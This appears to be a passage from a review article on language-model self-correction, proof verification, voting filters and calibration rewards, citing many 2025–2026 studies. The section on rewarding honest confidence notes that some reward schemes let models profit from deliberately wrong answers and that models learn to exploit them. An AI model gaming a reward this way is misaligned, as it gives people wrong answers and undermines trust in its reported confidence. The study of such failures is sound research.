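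The two conditions are not always enough, either. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, using prompts one of which was a plain request to verify the answer and explain. With that prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics score barely changed, from 91.5 to 91.0 percent, but Llama 2's common-sense score fell from 64.0 to 24.0 percent after one round.

Newer results support the advice about wording. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to the reading questions with five different requests for revision. All five requests lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Encouraging the models more strongly to change their answers spoiled more additional correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Across the whole study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of a model and a question set, including 20 of the 28 with reading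 questions. The claim that self-correction always fails no longer holds, but always asking for a revision still risks lowering accuracy.

### Keeping only the good revisions

A natural remedy is to let the model revise its answers but block harmful changes. Hu, in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), argues that this is no easier than the original problem of recognising whether an answer is right. A revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the first answer was right, so a rule that blocks only these revisions must identify which of the changed answers were originally right. The rule's AUROC at recognising harmful revisions equals its AUROC at recognising correct first answers among those the model changed.

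Hu had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then told them that other models had chosen a different option and let them answer again. Across six model families, the best available signals of whether the first answer was right had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.89. A rule based on confidence could block about 95 percent of harmful revisions only by also blocking most other revisions. Hu also shifted the models' activations along a direction associated with being correct, which changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and other revisions rose and fell together.

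The equivalence is true by definition, but it is narrower than it may seem. Hu labels any change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong, so the AUROC measures how well a rule can prevent harm, not how well it can pick successful revisions. The models also saw only each other's choices, without arguments or evidence. A critique that exposes a contradiction gives a model new grounds for judging its first answer, though how often critiques do this depends on the task.

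Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the effect of self-correction differs greatly between tasks. In one task, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check clause by clause. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6 to 93.6 percent without changing any correct answers to incorrect ones.

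On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which offer no such check, the same model first got 11.0 percent right. When it revised its answers, it kept only 23 percent of the right ones (K) and corrected 12 percent of the wrong ones (R). Its accuracy still rose to 13.5 percent because it had started with many more wrong answers than right ones. The rise was not statistically significant, and it looks more like the result of a second guess than a correction, since the chance that a revised answer was right depended only slightly on whether the first had been. The study did not compare revision with a vote over several fresh answers, so it does not show that revision was the best use of the extra computation, even where it clearly helped.

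Rules for deciding when to revise have had mixed results. In Zhang's study, always revising lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the reading questions from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising only when a trained classifier predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0. On questions about cause and correlation, always revising raised another Qwen model's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but using its classifier left accuracy at 56.1. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records do not show that every classifier was tested on different data from that used to tune it.

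### What happens when the model keeps checking

Many systems have the model revise only the answers it judges wrong, repeating the process until it approves one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studies such a loop in eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The model writes its reasoning in separate steps and judges the result. If it rejects the result, it names the first faulty step and restarts from just before that step.

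The loop raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent when an answer key was used to decide which solutions needed work. It did more harm than good when the models judged their own solutions. The table compares one verdict per round with three ways of combining nine verdicts. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the starting accuracy above which each loop loses more correct answers than it gains.

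| When the loop revises | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is "wrong" | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine is "wrong" | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine are "wrong" | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

Requiring all nine verdicts to agree nearly halved both the damage and the repairs, so the break-even point hardly moved. Changing a filter's threshold involves the same trade-off.

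The models' specificity, the share of correct answers that they left alone, also fell sharply over repeated rounds. This could happen even if their judgment did not get worse, because an answer leaves the loop when the model approves it, and the correct answers that remain tend to be those the model already doubted. Each further round still puts those answers at risk.

When the loop ended with the model approving an answer, it had made only 2.5 percent of the initially correct answers wrong, compared with 77.4 percent when it ran out of rounds. Samanta and colleagues added a rule that restores the first answer if the model never approves a revision, or if it rejects a solution but cannot find a faulty step. With this rule, the loop corrected more answers than it made wrong in nearly every round.

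### Finding an error and fixing it

A model can detect an error from a single contradiction, but to fix the error it needs a correct alternative, which it may be unable to find or may never have learned. In a finished Sudoku, for example, two 7s in one row show that the grid is wrong but not which 7 to change, and the real mistake may have come many moves earlier. Gemma 3 27B changed nearly every answer it had flagged as wrong, but most of its new answers were also wrong.

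A model can also fix an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured both abilities on the same wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 labelled 82 percent of its 168 wrong solutions "incorrect" but fixed only 27 percent when asked to correct them. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10 percent of its 148 wrong solutions "incorrect" but fixed 29 percent. Both models are old, and Li asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82 percent may partly reflect a habit of answering "incorrect". Even so, the gaps between detection and repair are hard to explain if repair depends on detection.

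Results from Bilal and colleagues also suggest that rewriting can improve answers without much diagnosis of their errors. They took eight solutions to each problem, put each through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting, and then held a majority vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.0 percent on MATH-500 this way, compared with 29.4 percent for a vote over the eight original solutions. Without the critique step, it still scored 55.6 percent. Much of the gain may come from extra computation, because each refined solution took 12 more model calls than an original one.

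Knowing where the mistake is helps if the location is right. Samanta and colleagues found that restarting from before the first error was two to four times as likely to succeed as restarting from after it. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5's own hints about the location lowered its repair rate from 27 to 15 percent, but many of those hints were probably wrong.

A model that can recognise bad reasoning may still fail to recover from it when it appears in the model's own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave reasoning models a passage about an unrelated question, and most recognised it as irrelevant. When the researchers placed the same passage in the models' own reasoning, the models tended to continue it, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

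### Models trained to backtrack

Newer reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, reject a step and try another. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a second model introduced a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued as if it had written the whole text. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics.

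| Model | No inserted error | Inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

R1 recovered from nearly all the errors. The larger ordinary models also recovered from many of them, so training for long reasoning seems to strengthen an ability they already have. QwQ's ability to recover depended on the style of the opening. When another model had written it, QwQ's accuracy after an inserted error fell to 24 percent, while R1's stayed at 87 percent. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these errors, like other planted errors, may be easier to catch than natural ones.

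Once a reasoning model has reached an answer, further checking adds much less. *First Try Matters* found that the text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the output of eight reasoning models but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The researchers also trained two ordinary models on solutions with either one candidate answer or six. Training on the longer solutions gave 4.05 points more accuracy, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The study does not count corrections a model makes before its first answer, which is when R1 had to catch the inserted errors.

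Backtracking therefore moves much of the correction into the first attempt, which raises accuracy and leaves fewer and harder errors for a separate revision to fix. Zhang's results for two reasoning models on school mathematics fit this. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started at 80 percent and gained 6.5 points from revision. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5 percent, fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. It kept 97.5 percent of its correct answers (K) and fixed 27 percent of its wrong ones (R), which puts the break-even point at 91.5 percent, just below its starting accuracy. About half of its first attempts reached a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, so with a higher limit it might have started higher and had even less to gain.

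## Checking proofs when there is no answer key

A model can test a numerical answer by solving the problem again or taking a vote among several attempts, but to check a proof it has to judge the argument itself. Every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same statement, so agreement between the endings is no evidence that a proof is correct. Comparing the steps doesn't work either, because two correct proofs may not share any.

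A checker can fail by overlooking a fatal gap or by objecting to a step that a mathematician would accept. Longer proofs give it more chances to raise a false objection. Suppose a checker wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound steps, independently, and rejects a proof after any objection. It will reject about 10 percent of valid ten-step proofs and 33 percent of valid forty-step proofs. If it also notices a fatal step 80 percent of the time, it will accept a forty-step proof with one fatal step about 14 percent of the time, because it must both miss that step and raise no false objection. In another 6 percent of cases, it will miss the fatal step but reject the proof because it objected to sound steps.

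Experts do not always agree on when an omission in a proof counts as a gap. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes how paid specialists spent two days grading the second round of First Proof, in which models attempt research problems set by mathematicians. The graders counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, which journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline by that standard, so the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten. A checker that disagrees with the label on a borderline proof may not be wrong.

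### University-level proofs

Kong and colleagues reduced this ambiguity in AdvancedMathBench by having expert annotators read each proof to the end. The annotators separated fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, which a small correction can fix. They recorded the first fatal step and all the recoverable errors. Some earlier datasets marked only the first error, which in model-written proofs is often a minor slip that comes before the fatal step.

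The table shows the mistakes that two checkers made on the 888 proofs. The checkers are GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting (GPT-5.5-xhigh) and a much weaker open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

| | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| **Invalid proofs accepted** | **112** | **251** |
| Reasoning error missed | 74 | 152 |
| Structural error missed | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy error missed | 11 | 34 |
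| Assumption or other error missed | 2 | 6 |
| **Valid proofs rejected** | **95** | **17** |
| Rejected through excessive strictness | 94 | 12 |
| Rejected for other reasons | 1 | 5 |

Combined with the two models' acceptance rates, these counts imply that about 410 to 420 of the proofs, a little under half, are invalid. If a filter had kept only the proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, about 77 percent of them would have been valid, compared with 53 percent of the whole set. For Intern-S2, the figure would have been about 64 percent. But GPT-5.5 also rejected many more valid proofs than Intern-S2 did, often because it treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or an unimportant choice of notation as a real error.

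Reasoning and structural errors together account for 88 percent of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted and 84 percent of those that Intern-S2 accepted. Reasoning errors include unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations, while structural errors include missing parts and wrong references to earlier steps. Kong and colleagues take these high percentages as a sign that models have trouble judging an argument as a whole. But these errors may also be the most common ones in the set, in which case they would make up most of the misses even if they were no harder to notice than others.

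GPT-5.5 made different mistakes when writing proofs than when checking them. Of its 94 failed proofs, 41 had the wrong strategy, such as aiming at the wrong goal or misreading the problem, and only 2 had structural errors. It therefore seldom left its own proofs incomplete, yet it overlooked 25 structural errors in proofs it was checking, which suggests that avoiding a kind of error and spotting it are different skills.

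Kong and colleagues also tested whether the checkers rejected proofs for the right reason. A second model compared each checker's explanation with the experts' analysis, and its grades matched those of human graders 96.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of invalid proofs but gave an adequate explanation for only 55 percent of all invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason. These faulty explanations don't affect a filter that only discards proofs, but if a system sends them back to the prover, the prover may repair the wrong step.

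Kong and colleagues compared solving with checking on 31 problems from the harder part of the benchmark, which is at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Eleven models wrote proofs for these problems and judged 91 existing proofs of them. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Own proofs correct | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
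| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% |

Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). They tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), although with eleven models that could be chance. Proof-writing ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with a score that combines performance on valid and invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 solved the most problems but accepted barely half of the valid proofs, while GLM-5.2 had the best combined score but solved little more than a third of the problems. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best prover is also the best checker.

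An automatic verifier graded the proofs, so the solving scores depend on its judgments. It accepted a proof only if it approved it in all eight separate readings. On 94 expert-labeled proofs that it had not seen in training, it still accepted 15 percent of the invalid ones and rejected 21 percent of the valid ones.

### Expanding every step

A model that reads a proof as a whole may miss a false step because the surrounding text is sound and the step is written in the same confident style. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tests an agent that splits a proof into its smallest deductions and must write each one out in more detail before approving it. For each deduction, the agent lists the statements from the proof, the outside theorems and the trivial background facts it uses. An outside theorem needs a proof or an exact citation, and the agent must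 confirm that the theorem's conditions hold.

Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" once everything it relies on has support, and "flawed" only if the agent finds a specific error and confirms it on a second look. The agent accepts the proof if every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

The test used 21 machine-written proofs of First Proof problems. Experts judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. Three simpler pipelines checked the same proofs. One asked GPT-5.4 for a verdict on the whole text. Another gave the whole text to Codex 5.4, the model behind the agent, with instructions to be strict and read sentence by sentence. In the third, software split each proof into sentences and Codex judged them one at a time. A rejection counted as correct only if the checker also identified a faulty step. The table gives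 averages over three runs.

| Pipeline | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct in total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, separate sentences | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Step-by-step agent | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

The whole-proof pipelines accepted flawed proofs that presented false mathematical claims in a rigorous-looking format, and rejected valid proofs over standard notation. The agent accepted no invalid proofs, but it judged the same total number of proofs correctly as the simple sentence-by-sentence method. Compared with that method, the agent's careful record of sources led it to reject one more invalid proof, but also one more valid proof.

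The agent's three false rejections all involved unstated conventions. One proof assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Specialists in that area assume this, but the general definition does not guarantee it. The agent accepted the proof after seeing a reference solution and the problem's original conditions. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which are positive in practice but could be zero under the stated condition. A reader from outside the field might want both assumptions written down, so these objections are less serious than missing a fatal error.

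Twenty-one proofs are too few to rank the methods. A method that accepted none of the ten invalid proofs could still have a false acceptance rate as high as 31 percent, and repeating the test three times on the same proofs adds little information. The valid and invalid proofs also came mostly from different systems. Google DeepMind's Aletheia wrote nine of the 11 valid proofs, while eight of the ten invalid ones came from baseline models that experts had criticised for clear logical failures. A checker could therefore do well by noticing which proofs looked like a weaker system's work. The flawed proof that all three simpler pipelines wrongly accepted was one of Aletheia's.

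Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when a plain prompt asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. According to the study, Gemini may have learned about the First Proof problems from public discussions. That would explain why it did much worse on AdvancedMathBench, where it rejected only 49 percent of the invalid proofs. But the two tests also used different prompts, and the First Proof set may be easier to judge.

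### A checker that could not approve

All of these tests had expert labels, but an agent working on an open problem has none, so nobody may notice if its checker stops working. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, recorded every model call in such a system during three full runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694. In the problem it worked on, two people exchange bits over a channel while an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians want to know the largest share of erased bits that a code can always survive. So far they know only that it is at least 3/5 and at most 2/3.

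In each run, a different model wrote the proofs. When an attempt claimed to be complete, the system sent it to three verifiers, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three had to approve it. Twelve of 37 attempts got that far, and none passed. In ten of the twelve, however, Claude had returned either an API error or nothing the software could read. The software recorded each of these failures as "not approved", so it would have rejected even a perfect proof in those ten cases. The runs finished normally, and the records looked like ordinary unanimous rejections.

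When a verifier fails to return a verdict, the system should not count that as approval, but counting it as rejection hides the failure. After a rejection, the prover can use the verifier's reasons to revise its argument, but a failed review provides no reasons, so the system should request another review. Counting failures as rejections also distorts measurements of the verifier's accuracy. A verifier that returns no verdict on ten wrong proofs and rejects two others appears to have caught all twelve, though it has judged only two. Testing it on a valid proof would expose the fault, but none may be available for an open problem.

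When every verifier must accept a proof, even rare failures to answer can make the system reject many valid proofs. If each of three verifiers independently fails to answer 5 percent of the time, the system will reject 14 percent of valid proofs for this reason alone. Allowing a third verdict, "undecided", avoids this. The step-by-step agent can mark a single step as undecided, but not a whole proof. It rejects a proof after five attempts without progress, even if it has found no error.

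The working verifiers disagreed in a useful way. Gemini approved three of the twelve proofs, all of which put the unknown value at 2/3, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. Gemini had written ten of the twelve proofs, so at least one of the three it approved was its own. No expert has examined those three proofs, though Xu and colleagues still regard the problem as open. Their data cannot show whether a different model was necessary or a second review by Gemini would also have raised objections.

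The system also kept a library of lemmas, smaller results that later attempts could reuse. A model extracted them from both proof attempts and reviews, keeping only statements that the text both made and proved. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from reviews, all of them critiques of rejected proofs. One reviewer pointed out that balancing p against 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not the 5/8 stated in the proof. The library stored this correction as a lemma. The arithmetic is correct, but the equation came from a failed argument, so a later prover could mistake 4/9 for a fact about the open problem.

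These 24 lemmas did reach the provers, and 174 of the library's 1,469 answers cited at least one of them. They made up 26 percent of the library, though some were true but trivial. The other 69 lemmas were no safer, because they came from proof attempts that no check had approved. But the 24 had lost the information that a reviewer had written them to refute something. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this harmed later attempts, and they studied only one problem.

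### From hundreds of problems to a few results

In early 2026, Google DeepMind used Aletheia on 700 conjectures labelled open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model screened the results in ordinary mathematical language, and human experts then checked whether they were correct. Thirteen problems were resolved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were existing solutions that the system had found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open. The ratio also does not show how many correct solutions the screening threw away.

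OpenAI's October 2026 release raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI presented 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

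Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's collection came with a complete formal proof in Lean. For those, the main remaining check was whether the formal statement matched the original problem, and at the time no one had done this for the collection. According to the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some results without formal proofs could have issues. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

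A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts a day after their release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, helps explain how such an error can go unnoticed. It notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both may involve only a couple of symbols. A wrong sign may be a slip that is corrected in the next line, or it may invalidate everything after it. To tell which, the checker has to follow the sign through the rest of the argument.

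By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts, and all 17 known problems together are about 2.4 percent. These figures are minimums, because mathematicians had had only four days to read the manuscripts. They also mix fatal errors with fixable ones.

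These figures are not false acceptance rates either. To calculate the false acceptance rate of OpenAI's checks, outsiders would need to know how many wrong proofs the model wrote and how many of those the checks stopped. The release covers less than a tenth of the problems the model received. For the other 3,600 or so, the model may have found no proof, a wrong proof that the checks caught, or a correct proof that they rejected. Only ten of the published proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A low rate of withdrawals could therefore mean that the checks were good, that the model made few mistakes, or that readers had not yet found the errors.

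The three withdrawals also show why manuscripts that build on one another need separate treatment. For example, a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depended on two other new results in the same release. If the new argument and those two results each have a 95 percent chance of being right, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are right is about 86 percent. When many manuscripts depend on one weak result, a single mistake by the checker can quickly raise the count of faulty manuscripts.

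Closer reading can find many more errors than early withdrawals suggest. Liu describes a checking system called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central mathematical problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The preprints were not a random sample, so the result doesn't give an error rate for OpenAI's work in general.

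In another case that Liu reports, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. OSVerify also ran on frontier models, so its way of organising the check probably contributed to the difference. All of these examples involve flawed manuscripts, so they cannot show how often OSVerify would report errors in a sound one.

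## Ways to make the filter better

A better filter rejects more wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones, which moving the threshold cannot do. Drawing several samples and comparing them takes the fewest resources, since it needs no training. Training a model to judge answers takes more, reading a model's activations requires access to its internals, and a formal proof can take more work than the original answer. A stronger model from another family can also check the answers, although it will share some of the first model's errors.

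### Voting among samples

In a confidence-weighted vote, the answer with the highest total confidence score wins, rather than the answer that the most samples give. Suppose three samples for the speed question give 45, each with a confidence of 50, and two give 40, each with a confidence of 90. The majority vote picks 45, but the weighted vote picks 40, by 180 to 150.

In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these votes on graduate-level science questions and four sets of competition mathematics, with 128 samples per question. They calculated confidence from token probabilities near the end of each solution instead of asking the model to state a number. They also tested a filter that fits two bell curves to the 128 scores for a question and drops the samples in the lower group. The filter then finds the most likely wrong answer among the dropped samples and removes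 samples with that answer from the upper group, unless it is also the upper group's leading answer. A weighted vote among the remaining samples picks the final answer.

| Accuracy over all questions | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Weighted vote without the lower group | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 77.0% | 76.0% |
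| Full method, with a prompt to reflect when confidence drops | 77.8% | 76.5% |

Weighting alone added only 0.2 points, and most of the improvement came from dropping the lower group. Nearly a third of the smaller model's total gain came from one competition with just 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The filter is crude, labelling individual answers of the smaller model correctly only about 60 percent of the time. It raised the share of correct answers among the samples from 69 to 78 percent. These figures imply that it kept roughly 60 percent of the correct samples and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Losing so many correct samples does little harm when many copies of the correct answer remain to win the vote, but it is more dangerous when the correct answer appears only once or twice.

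Weighting and filtering cannot remove self-consistent errors, because every sample gives the same wrong answer. These errors can be common. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three open models answer questions about company filings and then drew eight more samples per question. Qwen3-8B got 30 percent of the questions wrong, and in about 62 percent of those cases all eight samples agreed with the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B made more errors, but this happened in about 13 percent of them.

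### Training a model to judge answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. SCoRe, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, used reinforcement learning to teach models to improve their answers on a second attempt. More recent work directly trains models to judge whether an answer is correct.

Chen and colleagues had three Qwen 2.5 models solve mathematics problems, labelled the solutions using an answer key, and asked the same models to judge whether the solutions were correct. They rewarded a model only when its verdict matched the label. Each batch contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by always answering "correct". The table shows how accurately the models then judged solutions by a different model.

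| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve problems | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The smallest model improved most. Training the largest model to verify was only 0.7 points better than training it to solve, so the benefit for a frontier model could be small. These figures combine false acceptances and false rejections, so they do not show how many correct answers the trained checker would discard.

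After verification training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4 percent of problems, against 38.9 percent after ordinary training, but used only about a quarter as many tokens. Filtering brought a modest gain. Adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote over 32 samples raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2 to 56.4 percent after verification training, but lowered it from 54.2 to 53.0 percent after training to solve problems.

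Chen and colleagues left out questions on which every sampled solution was wrong, because they considered these too hard to learn from. But this removes every question on which the model gave the same wrong answer in all its samples, so the model isn't trained to catch self-consistent errors.

Proofs need a different source of labels. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score machine-written proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if fatally flawed. They then rewarded a verifier for matching those scores. But a verifier that correctly gave a proof 0 could earn full marks even if the fault it described did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating.

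The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. The second check therefore improved the explanations, which a prover uses to repair its proof, but not the filter. The second model produced the ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

Shao and colleagues then trained the prover to assess its own work. Before this, it tended to approve its own proofs even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails can receive 0.24, while one that calls the same proof complete receives nothing.

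On the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times, and keeps revising the best until one passes all 64 checks or the search reaches its limit. Expert graders found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Requiring a proof to pass every check can reject many sound proofs. If each check independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the proof has a 53 percent chance of passing all 64. If the error rate is 5 percent, that chance falls below 4 percent. In this system, a false rejection usually just leads to another revision.

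A flaw the model never notices will pass all 64 checks and can also enter the training data. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no genuine fault. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but any error the checks missed would have trained the next verifier to accept it.

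### Rewarding honest confidence

The one point that ordinary reinforcement learning gives for a correct answer does not depend on stated confidence. The Brier score adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence, equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average penalty is

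p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term in the second line depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60 percent, stating 95 percent adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the average penalty.

Used alone, however, the Brier score can reward bad answers. An answer with an even chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, has an average penalty of 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has none. Adding the point for correctness fixes this. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance p of being correct, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

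Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with a 25 percent chance of being right scores −0.125 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which reward schemes avoid this problem and reports that models can learn to exploit the others on real question sets.

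In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with the combined reward on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the result with ordinary training.

| | Ordinary reward, stated confidence | Ordinary reward, token probabilities | Combined reward, stated confidence |
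|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The new reward made stated confidence informative and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the kind of question used in training, though, the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did, so a filter with an adjustable threshold would have gained nothing from the new reward. Stated confidence ranked answers better on other kinds of question.

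Calibration can also improve without better discrimination, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Before training, three open reasoning models stated confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that a model produces, so it had few low scores to strengthen. In one run with the combined reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise, apparently because the model's stated confidence moved between a few high values. The trained model's average AUROC on mathematics was still higher than the original model's (0.82 against 0.72), so the limit is not absolute.

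Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples with varied confidence before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share that were correct and that answer's own result. If 20 percent were correct, the target is 60 percent for a correct answer and 10 percent for a wrong one. After this fine-tuning, training with the combined reward produced an average AUROC of 0.86 on mathematics, up from 0.82, and 0.71 on general questions, up from 0.69. Accuracy also rose slightly. Fine-tuning alone cut the original model's calibration error on general questions from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so it would have made a filter worse.

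### Learning which answers to show

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). For a chosen threshold τ, a correct answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and "I don't know" scored zero. Answering therefore has a better expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above τ.

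The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of extra parameters trained to predict whether an answer was correct. The baseline filter used the original model's P(True), adjusted to match the model's accuracy on 500 labelled questions. On 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, the baseline let through answers to 20.2 percent of questions, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9 percent, of which 14.5 percent were wrong. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with about the same number of wrong ones.

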